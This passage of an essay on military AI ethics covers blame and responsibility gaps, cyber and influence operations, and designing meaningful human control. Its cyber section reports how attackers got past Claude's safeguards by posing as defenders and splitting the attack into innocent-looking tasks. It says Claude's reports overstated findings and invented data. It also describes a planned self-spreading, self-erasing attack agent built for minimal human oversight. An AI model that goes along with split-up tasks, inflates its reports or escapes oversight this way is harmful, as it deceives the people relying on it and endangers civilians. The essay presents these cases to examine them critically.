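Crawford observes that armies tend to attribute excessive civilian deaths to the failings of individuals, either "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions under the strain of war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose working conditions stop them from acting on their own judgement, and who then take the blame for the result or blame themselves.

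According to Devitt, a person is to blame for a harm only if their action caused it or contributed significantly to it, and the action was faulty. They must also have known the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone with false information is not to blame unless they kept themselves from being properly informed. An army can undermine each of these conditions without giving anyone an unlawful order, for example by hiding how the software reached its answer or allowing too little time to question it.

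Staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about the school in Minab. They share the fault if they had time to look at a recent satellite picture and didn't. If the pace of the first day left them no time, more of the fault belongs to those who set that pace and those who had cut the team that might have checked. The public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

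Bad working conditions usually reduce a person's fault without removing it. An officer who knows that one minute isn't enough can say so, or refuse to approve the target. Devitt wants soldiers to look out for conditions that "cook" them and to report the systems responsible, which is reasonable advice, though a corporal takes a much greater risk in following it than a colonel does.

### A strike in which everyone has a defence

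In a hypothetical case, four reasonable decisions lead to a wrongful death. An army is hunting rocket launchers hidden among farms. An analyst studies pictures from the previous evening, sees no civilians in a small area and marks it as empty for 12 hours, as the rules allow. The developer of an autonomous drone has warned the army that its software will mistake farm machinery for a launcher about one time in 50, so the drone is suitable only for areas without civilians.

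The commander reads the assessment and the warning. Rockets from the area killed people in a nearby town during the night, and jamming rules out piloted drones, so the commander authorises the autonomous one. An operator confirms that the paperwork is in order and launches it 11 hours after the analyst's pictures were taken. But a family has come home at dawn to spray its crops. The drone classifies the sprayer as a launcher and kills the family.

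The analyst followed a rule that had worked before, and the developer gave a fair warning. The commander heeded it and was trying to protect a town. The operator had no newer information and, after launch, no link to the drone. Small changes to these facts would make any of them culpable. If the commander had heard that families were returning every morning, authorising the drone would have been reckless. If the developer had tested the software only on pictures of tanks, the warning would have been worthless.

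On these facts it would be unfair to convict any of the four, but somebody also wrote the 12-hour rule. Suppose that families return before one launch in 20. Since the software then makes its mistake one time in 50, each launch has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a family, and a commander can reasonably expect that any one launch won't kill one. But a headquarters that plans 1,000 launches should expect about one such killing. Crawford calls such deaths systemic collateral damage, because they result from an army's rules and procedures, and says armies often pass them off as accidents.

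How much blame the headquarters deserves depends on what it could have done. If a fresh picture an hour before launch would have shown most returning families with few drawbacks, it should have required one. The same thing could have happened with artillery, so most of the difficulty comes from dividing the work among many people rather than from autonomy. Autonomy did remove a last look at the sprayer, and whoever decided the army could do without that look should have to defend the decision.

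### Feeling responsible

How people feel about a wrong doesn't settle who was responsible for it. The operator who launched the drone might feel terrible for years, while the officer who wrote the rule might never think about it. Feelings still matter because people who don't feel that their actions are their own may take less care over them.

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) studied this by having pairs of volunteers in Belgium take turns giving each other real, painful electric shocks for money. Sometimes the volunteers chose freely whether to give a shock, and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. The researchers again measured agency by how short the delay seemed between an action and its effect, here a key press and a tone.

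The 39 civilian students judged the delay shorter when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The 38 first-year officer cadets showed no such difference, because their sense of agency seemed low even when they were free to choose. It didn't matter whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders. A second study compared first-year cadets, privates and new lieutenants who had about five years of officer training. The lieutenants' results resembled the civilians', while the privates' sense of agency stayed low whether or not they had a choice.

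Caspar and colleagues suggest that training people to answer for their decisions may restore a sense of agency that obedience has weakened. This finding is encouraging but tentative, because they compared different people at one time instead of following anyone through training, and the lieutenants had far more education than the privates. When participants chose freely, the difference between lieutenants and first-year cadets was not statistically significant. Almost nobody disobeyed, so the study can't show whether a stronger sense of agency helps soldiers refuse an unlawful order.

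These experiments did not involve machines. The evidence from the Belgian cadets is more relevant there, because they said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI adviser. Together, the results suggest that a private who works under both an officer and a targeting system could feel that a strike was hardly their own doing, though nobody seems to have tested that combination. The private would still have a legal duty to refuse a criminal order.

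### Whom people blame, and how people avoid it

Sparrow assumed that people would find it hard to take the idea of a morally responsible machine seriously. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this by giving 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of his case. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and it bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that an experienced human pilot was flying the aircraft, and others that an AI system was.

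Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot, but gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the midpoint in Japan. In all three countries, they held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot. The general and the pilot, human or AI, received about the same total blame in both versions, so people who read about the AI seem to have shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general.

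Kneer and Christen at one point describe their results as partly excusing commanders who work with machines. Their figures show the opposite for the general, although participants blamed a general who sent the AI less than they blamed a human pilot who dropped the bomb. A 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, which they also cite, found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate to machines than to people. Whom the public blames may therefore depend heavily on the details of the case.

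These results support what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap. People want to punish somebody even where, on Sparrow's view, nobody deserves it. A government under pressure after a massacre might punish the nearest operator to satisfy them. It might also let them blame the software, which would do the government no harm. However, the participants were judging one short story online, and none had lost a relative.

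People may also use machines to avoid blaming themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it.

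Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were more likely to choose the AI, presumably because keeping the money would otherwise have troubled them more. This suggests that the smaller gifts were not due to selfish people choosing it. Keeping a few dollars is very different from ordering a strike, and an officer answers to commanders and lawyers. But if the effect carries over, conscientious officers may be especially tempted to let a system share a decision they dislike.

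### Filler and Schwarz on keeping responsibility human

Leaders may be tempted to pass a decision through confidence scores and validation checks until the violence feels technically authorised and no longer their own, which Filler calls a "moral car wash". Filler thinks any accountability gap results from an institution's choice or negligence, and so is avoidable. Developers should answer for flaws they could foresee, operators for their judgement on the spot, commanders for authorising the system, and states for the laws and institutions around it. Computer logs can show who knew what, but a person still has to answer for what the logs show.

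Filler argues that a commander who understands a weapon and sets its limits delegates the execution but remains responsible, even if nobody approves each shot. In this view, meaningful human control depends mostly on decisions made before launch. A commander who rejects an AI system that would have spared civilians, because an older method feels morally safer, also shares responsibility for their deaths.

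Schwarz also wants responsibility to stay with people, but she means more by the word. Her essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) traces it to the Latin for pledging something in return. For her, to be responsible is to answer to other people, including those an army uses force against. She complains that work on "responsible AI" is largely about making systems comply with the law, even though a lawful act may still be wrong.

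Filler agrees with Schwarz that compliance isn't enough, and wants officers to learn practical judgement as well as rules. But Filler makes "responsibility by design" one of three main requirements, while Schwarz says efforts to achieve it can crowd out ethical thought. Filler asks how a commander can use these weapons and still take responsibility for the result, but Schwarz would first ask whether what armies are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future.

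In the farm case, Filler's approach would identify whoever accepted the 12-hour rule and remove them if they had been careless. That is more than Médecins Sans Frontières got after Kunduz. But the army could do all of this internally, with a complete log and a fair hearing, without the family's relatives hearing anything. Schwarz explains why that would be a failure, but her account is less useful to a commander deciding whether to launch the next drone. Her question about future violence is mainly for the governments that buy such weapons, since a commander under rocket fire can hardly answer it.

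## Cyber, electronic and influence missions

After a drone strike, the relatives of the dead know that somebody attacked. If a cyberattack shuts down part of a power grid and a hospital patient dies, the family may think it was an accident. Non-kinetic missions therefore make it even harder for victims to get an explanation from those responsible. In some cyber missions, machines already carry out most of the tasks.

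### Finding and using software flaws

A cyber attack often starts with a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading files without a password. Attackers find the flaw, write code that uses it (an exploit), break in, and move from computer to computer until they reach what they want.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, the company's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours searching a network, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another,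 Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and a person took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal.

People were still in the loop, since they chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. But they relied on Claude's reports, which often overstated its findings and sometimes included invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. These errors mostly wasted the intruders' time. An error about whether a computer ran a radar or a hospital ward would be much more serious, and a reviewer with ten minutes might not catch it.

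The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be testing a client's defences and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. If an army divided a mission among its staff in the same way, each person might see nothing to object to.

Google reported a case with even less human involvement in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found a server running a system called exploit_agent, which compared the code of popular web applications before and after security updates. The changes show where the flaw was, and any site that hasn't installed the update still has it. The system then wrote an exploit and ran it without human approval. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, so this may have been ordinary crime.

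The US Army is building its own teams of people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calling this "human-machine teaming each and every day". The agents help secure, defend and attack networks. People check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary and decide which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that all the work has a human in the loop for now.

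The same command is also planning ECHOTRIBBLE, an attack tool that Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, uncovered in documents for contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), an agent would enter an enemy network, find its target, copy itself onto nearby devices, disable or delete the target and then erase itself. Operators could set in advance what triggers an attack and where. According to the project's page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Nobody has said publicly whether a working version exists.

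Eubank was describing present practice, so his assurance doesn't contradict the plan. But the agent is also supposed to report back as little as possible, to avoid detection, so it couldn't keep requesting approval. Its operators would be in much the same position as someone who launches a drone that attacks without a radio link.

### Jamming and deceiving sensors

A jammer transmits strong noise on the frequency that a receiver is using, so a drone can no longer pick out its pilot's commands. Deception is a subtler method, such as sending a false navigation signal that can make a drone's software place it several kilometres from its real position. Software can help the jammer's operator by recognising an unfamiliar signal and retuning the jammer faster than a person could. The operator's main job is then to decide what to jam and for how long, and to check that friendly drones or local ambulances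 aren't using the same frequencies.

Russia's V2U attack drone is a documented example of how an enemy may adapt. CSIS found that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in late 2025 no longer carried the modems used in earlier ones. Russia may have had several reasons for removing them, but a drone without a radio has no control link to jam.

Jamming injures nobody directly, but it can take the human out of a kinetic mission. A soldier who jams an incoming drone may save everyone in the trench. If the drone's software can finish the attack alone, however, jamming only stops the pilot from steering it away when a bus pulls up beside the target. The soldier isn't wrong to jam the drone, but widespread jamming gives both armies a reason to build weapons that don't need a pilot.

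Attackers can also take control of a machine instead of cutting it off. *How Will Emerging Technological Revolutions Including Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Autonomous Systems*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that a cyber attack could turn robots into a threat to their own side.

### Producing and aiming messages

In an influence mission, people choose the audience and what they want it to believe or do. Software can write the messages, answer replies and hold thousands of conversations at once. In the best-documented covert use from 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI agents post comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, without telling the users. Critics called the experiment unethical, and the researchers discontinued it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the agents' persuasive tactics. Political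 campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold such conversations too, but much less is publicly known about how well theirs work.

In open conversation, AI is now more persuasive than the best people researchers could find. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

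The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell which partners had made things up.

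Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Getting people into such a conversation is also difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

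Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their conclusion seems right for elections, and it fits the complaint in Tadepalli (2026), *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that superhuman results in studies have not led to visible influence outside them.

War may be different, because an influence mission doesn't always need to change anyone's opinion for long. It might only need a soldier to reveal his unit's location, or a town's residents to flee and block a road for an afternoon. The donation experiment is closer to this, since it measured an act immediately after the conversation. But giving away a few pence from a bonus is easy, and a soldier has good reasons to distrust a stranger who writes to him. We can't infer much from either study about how he would respond.

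### How the ethical demands change

*Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) classifies military AI by purpose rather than function because the same software can serve many ends. A program that finds security flaws, for example, can help an army repair its own network or break into someone else's.

Each use in their scheme inherits the demands of the one before it. The table gives the main ones.

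| Use | Example | Main ethical demands |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Managing supplies, or scanning the army's own network for intruders | Transparency, privacy, freedom from unfair bias, and people's ability to contest what the system says |
| Adversarial, non-kinetic | Breaking into a hacker's system to delete data | The demands above, plus meaningful control, proportionality, attacking only legitimate targets, redress for mistakes and avoiding escalation |
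| Adversarial, kinetic | Identifying targets, or attacking them autonomously | The demands above, plus recognising surrender and respecting the enemy's dignity |

The largest change comes when an army moves from support to non-kinetic attack, because it starts acting against someone. An army that scans its soldiers' emails for signs of an intruder mainly has to worry about the soldiers' privacy. If it then breaks into the computer the intruder is using, it also has to consider who owns that computer and what else depends on it.

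Some of these demands are hard to meet when the force used isn't visible. Taddeo and colleagues point out that lawyers and philosophers developed the principle of proportionality for physical destruction. It is much less clear how to weigh damage to data or a service against a military advantage. Suppose an army cuts a district's electricity to blind a radar, and the local hospital has eight hours of generator fuel. If engineers restore the supply in six hours, perhaps nobody dies, but if they take ten, patients may. The harm depends on repairs that the attacker can't control and may not be able to observe.

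### Which forms of dehumanisation carry over

Cyber and influence crews were never on the battlefield, so machines can't remove them from it. But machines can remove them from decisions as fully as they can in other kinds of missions. For example, reviewers spent two to ten minutes on hours of Claude's work.

Perceptual dehumanisation, in which people see others as less than human, could be worse in cyber operations than in drone warfare. A Reaper crew may watch a man play with his children, while a cyber operator may see only a list of computers, with no sign that a hospital ward depends on one of them. Rai and colleagues found that people who saw victims as less human were more accepting of harm to them when the harm was a by-product. A patient's death caused by an attack meant to disable a radar is a clear example of such harm. But nobody seems to have tested cyber crews, and not all of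 them are so distant from their targets, since an operator who spends months reading a general's private messages may know him better than any sniper would.

Influence work fits digital dehumanisation most closely because it reduces the target to a profile with an age, a set of fears and a score for how likely each message is to move them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Sending a soldier a leaflet that truthfully explains how to surrender treats him as someone who can think, even if software selected him to receive it, but sending him a forged message from his wife does not.

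*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people before a conversation that a chatbot meant to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, reduced its estimated effect on all 60 policies tested. A covert influence mission depends on withholding that information. The work may also harm the people who do it, since UNSW's *Ethical principles* notes that information warfare often requires deep manipulation that armies don't expect from ordinary soldiers.

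Profiles may add little to a message's persuasive power, however. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that AI messages tailored to the individual were much more persuasive than a single generic one. An army shouldn't assume that collecting a profile will make its message work, and the profile can still wrong the person it describes.

An influence mission can also spread the older form of dehumanisation, which likens people to animals. Software that feels no hatred can write thousands of posts calling the enemy vermin, and people who read them may come to hate the enemy.

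### Whether non-kinetic missions are more humane

The case for these missions is simple and quite strong. If breaking into a railway's signalling network stops ammunition trains as well as bombing a bridge would, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the bomb. Engineers can also often restore the software, whereas bombing the bridge could kill a train driver. Even ECHOTRIBBLE's documents allow for disabling a target only temporarily.

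That argument compares one cyber attack with one bomb, and assumes that the cyber attack stays on its target. Experts told The Intercept that ECHOTRIBBLE's agents could pass through civilian networks, such as those of a water utility or small business, on their way to a target. An agent that copies itself onto neighbouring devices has many chances to damage systems its operators didn't know about. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) mentions a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration that have been partly blamed on Iran. Spoiled food harms civilians, though much less than bombing a shop would.

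Attackers can also be hard to identify. Google linked exploit_agent to Russian speakers because of comments in its files, but Realitatea's *Google* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove that the Russian state directed the attack, or even that the attackers were in Russia. Google's analysts found that current AI attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A self-erasing agent would be designed to leave fewer traces. A government that couldn't tell who had attacked it might do nothing or retaliate against the wrong country. For the victims, this would be worse than the responsibility gap, because someone could deserve the blame and never face it.

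Cheap and deniable attacks may also be more tempting. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials previewed a strategy that emphasised offensive operations and AI. Taddeo and colleagues warn that increasingly aggressive AI-driven attacks could provoke fiercer responses, which might eventually become kinetic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cyber attacks replace five air strikes that would have killed four people each, saving 20 lives. But because cyber attacks are easy, the army launches 200 of them, and one in 20 indirectly causes a death, so ten people die. The switch still saves ten lives overall, but if one of the attacks provokes a missile strike, that strike could kill more than ten people. Armies can count the air strikes they cancelled far more easily than the patients who died in a power cut, so they are likely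 to overestimate how humane the switch was.

A commander who would otherwise have bombed the bridge should therefore prefer to attack the signalling network, if the attack can be contained. The claim that non-kinetic war is generally more humane needs evidence that it replaces killing more often than it adds new attacks, and nobody seems to have that evidence.

### When surveillance data ends in a strike

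The comparison also assumes that an army can keep the two kinds of mission apart, but commanders already describe them in the same words. In ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, the head of the US Air Force's cyber command describes AI hacking as "Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, and Assess", the sequence that armed forces use for strikes.

A non-kinetic act can lead to a lethal strike, as in this invented example built from steps that CSIS documented in Ukraine. A Russian sergeant phones home and mentions the farmhouse where his unit is sleeping. Ukrainian forces intercept the call, which in itself hurts nobody. Software transcribes it and extracts the name of the village. An analyst matches the name to a farmhouse and marks it on the Delta map. A drone crew looks for a target nearby, sees a military truck outside and bombs the house.

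Bode distinguishes software that describes a situation from software that predicts what is likely or recommends what to do. The transcription software only describes. A second program might predict from the unit's calls that the farmhouse is a headquarters, and a third might recommend bombing it before dawn. None of them uses force, but each makes the bombing more likely. Bode warns that the data and results in such systems lack context crucial for understanding how people behave. The sergeant may have been repeating a rumour, or the farmer's family may still be living in the cellar, and neither possibility will appear on the map unless somebody has recorded it.

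This is a problem for Taddeo and colleagues' division. Transcribing calls would probably count as support, so it would carry the lightest demands. Kinetic uses must also meet the demands on support, but not the reverse. Yet if two villages have the same name and the analyst picks the wrong one, the mistake endangers the wrong family before anyone considers using force. The outdated record of the school in Minab caused harm in a similar way.

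The stricter demands would need to apply from the moment an army knows that its data may be used to choose targets, which in the farmhouse case is before anyone transcribes the call. Taddeo and colleagues could reply that the purpose changes once a targeting team uses the transcript, and that the stricter demands apply from then on. The team would then have to check the village again, but it may have only the mark on the map, while the recording that could reveal the mistake is in another system.

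## How a responsible team would be designed, trained and tested

An analyst who marks the wrong farmhouse on a map and an officer who approves bombing it each control part of a strike, but perhaps neither controls whether it hits the right people. Diplomats and campaigners call what such a team lacks "meaningful human control", meaning control that lets people make the moral decisions about force and take responsibility for them. The idea won wide support in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what engineers should build, or commanders do, to achieve it.

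### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that being in the loop isn't enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man who knows he should go outside to help a stranger, but can't because of agoraphobia, isn't responding to reasons. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for the weapon.

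Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one condition tracking. The whole system, including its operators and their screens, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children had walked into the area, the system must stop the attack when that happens. A system that acts correctly in one case may still fail this condition, because it must also be able to act correctly if the facts change. They mention an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that learned to recognise enemy trucks from winter pictures might likewise fail in spring after passing every test in winter.

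The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what its effects might be, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person needn't be at the controls during the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a drone and loses contact with it before it kills someone can still be responsible for the death.

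Tracing can fail even when everybody means well, if nobody both understands the software's flaws and feels responsible for its use. Programmers may know where their software goes wrong but assume that commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the software because nobody trained them properly.

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) argues that too few people pay attention to those who could connect the two groups. It calls these people integrators, and they include the project managers, lawyers and engineers who fit a system into an existing organisation. One of the paper's examples is the Signal group chat in which American officials discussed an attack on Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. The app's encryption worked, but one official's phone had stored a wrong number, which a test of the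 encryption alone would not have found.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. They also leave open whose reasons the system should follow if a legislature, a general and an operator disagree. But tracking at least suggests a practical test. Testers can change a fact that ought to stop an attack, for example by adding a child to the picture, and see whether the attack stops.

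### Decisions made in advance

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, propose that people should make every moral decision, though a machine may carry out one that people have already made. The people must also have enough time and information to decide, so that they aren't there only to take the blame.

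People can make moral decisions before an event, which van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, or during it, which they call realtime control. People have more time to think beforehand, but the facts may change before the machine acts. During the event they can use the latest facts, but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for last-minute changes.

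It isn't always clear whether a machine is carrying out a decision or making one. A guided torpedo carries one out, because the crew chose the ship before they fired. A naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship is a less clear case, because nobody chose a particular ship. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat seems to make at least part of the decision, because "threat" is so open to interpretation. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this as a spectrum on which experts have to place each system.

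Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes systems now in development that let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which a weapon may attack. How much the operator decides depends on how specific these instructions are. An operator who enters "hostile vehicles, in this district, until tomorrow" leaves nearly everything open, far more than one who enters "tanks, in this two-kilometre square, for the next 20 minutes". One way to place such a weapon on the spectrum would be to show the operator 20 scenes from the area and ask which objects the weapon would attack, because an operator who can't predict this hasn't made the whole decision.

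The rule also depends on what counts as a moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues include any decision that affects human values, such as privacy, so even how high a surveillance drone flies over a village can be a moral decision. They propose that a person either forbid low flight over civilians before the mission or take over when civilians appear.

The rule is harder to apply to software that ranks targets. Van Diggelen and colleagues prohibit any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, which a ranking does, yet they accept software that analyses options together with a person. The rule probably makes most sense as a requirement that people be able to see and reject what the machine has contributed.

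Militaries can also reduce how much a machine has to interpret by limiting where they use it. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun, can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles, but navies use this mode only in open water, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. For some systems no such conditions exist, so limiting their use in this way amounts to a ban.

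### One strike, task by task

In this invented case, a patrol clearing mines from a road comes under mortar fire from an orchard near a hamlet. The patrol has a surveillance drone and a small attack drone that flies at 25 metres a second. The developer has warned that the software sometimes mistakes irrigation pipes for mortar tubes.

| Task | Morally sensitive? | Who does it | If time runs out or the link fails |
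|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area and what to look for | Yes | Company commander, before the patrol leaves | The drones stay on the ground |
| Fly the search pattern | No, within those limits | Surveillance drone | It flies home |
| Pick out possible mortars | Yes, because this steers what people look at | Operator first, then software | Nobody nominates a target |
| Judge what the object is and who is near it | Yes | Operator and patrol commander | The patrol takes cover or pulls back |
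| Decide whether to attack | Yes | Patrol commander | No attack |
| Fly to the orchard | No | Attack drone | It breaks off and comes down in an empty field chosen beforehand |
| Make the final approach | Yes | Drone steers, operator watches and can abort | In the last ten seconds it continues, but only if the commander agreed to this for this target |
| Look for wounded people and mistakes | Yes | Operator, with the surveillance drone | The patrol reports the site as unchecked |

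If the system doesn't attack when time runs out, people could die because the mortar will keep firing. The table still allows the commander to decide quickly, which may take only a few seconds if the commander can see the mortar. But it doesn't allow a system to treat silence as approval by attacking unless someone vetoes the attack in time.

The exception for the last ten seconds is the hardest part to justify. Ten seconds is 250 metres of flight, about the distance at which portable jammers in Ukraine cut the link. Without the exception, anyone with a jammer could stop every attack, but the exception also means that a child who runs into the orchard at the last moment may die. The patrol would take a similar risk by firing a mortar back, since nobody can recall a shell. But the commander should choose the number of seconds for each target, and beside a busy road it might be zero.

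The operator also can't be busy with something else when the drone needs watching, or the patrol will have created a moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

Van Diggelen and colleagues tried out an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where an explosion had hit a block of flats. Unarmed robot dogs helped them search for victims, and the scenarios included robots out of sight and a lost connection. The soldiers thought control was important, but some didn't want to have to approve many of the robots' activities to keep it. They also felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing. In response, the researchers planned to limit how much the robots communicate and to show soldiers where the robots are and what they are doing.

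For laboratory tests, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest measuring whether people feel in control, whether they have the skill, time and information to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical. The second measure seems the most useful, since people can feel in control of a system that is misleading them and may approve of a careless decision because it turned out well. Eight soldiers' impressions of an early design can reveal problems, but they can't show that the design leads to better decisions.

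### Review time and an independent first look

The table depends on the operator really looking and the commander really deciding. Enough review time is meant to prevent approval without judgement, but nobody seems to have established how many minutes are enough, and it must depend on what the reviewer has to check. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, but nobody can find out in ten seconds whether a warehouse also contains a clinic. An army could list the checks that each kind of target requires, time its staff doing them, and use the result as the minimum review time.

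Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's is meant to keep the machine's answer from determining what they see. The cadets did this and seldom switched to a wrong answer, but every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show whether the order made any difference. People who answered first in the experiment with the robot adviser still often gave way to it, perhaps because they couldn't look at the image again. Judging first probably helps most when people can go back to the evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage independent checking. An army could test whether the order matters simply by showing half of its reviewers the machine's answer first.

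An independent look at one target doesn't help with the triage trap, because the software has already left other targets off the list. One remedy would be for staff to write down each morning what they most want to attack, and what they most want to protect, before they open the software's list. This would take much less work than a second review of every target.

### Showing uncertainty and calibrating trust

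An accurate display of uncertainty should help people trust the software when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it isn't. The cadets did heed such signals, switching more often when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested. But Kahn and colleagues had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a label that had no bearing on accuracy. Officers who have learned to heed confidence ratings would be easy to mislead with false ones.

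Distrust can also be a problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. As Schneier reports in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the machine's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But less distrust is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve trust, and people in a study may be more careful than tired officers in wartime. According to Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

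A general warning that the software makes mistakes may lead people to ignore it altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers watch short videos and decide whether to shoot an approaching stranger with a remote-controlled gun. Some clips had labels, like those from recognition software, that named the objects on the screen, sometimes wrongly. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly.

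Wrong labels didn't seem to mislead the trainees, but correct labels didn't help them either, and they needed help. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to choose wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The researchers had warned all the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may be why they ignored them. Without an unwarned group for comparison, the trainees may also simply have trusted their own eyes.

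A specific warning, such as "this picture is six days old" or "this model confuses pipes with mortars", would probably be more useful because the reviewer would know what to check. None of these studies tested such warnings.

Calibrating trust means matching it to how accurate a system is. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises* (Johnson, 2026) recommends trust calibration systems for software that advises on strategic decisions, along with mandatory ways to override it and context-specific training. A 2026 conference version of the paper adds different levels of override, a log of dissent, and the frequency of overrides as a measure of how well people and AI are working together. The value of these proposals depends on whether anyone knows how accurate the system is.

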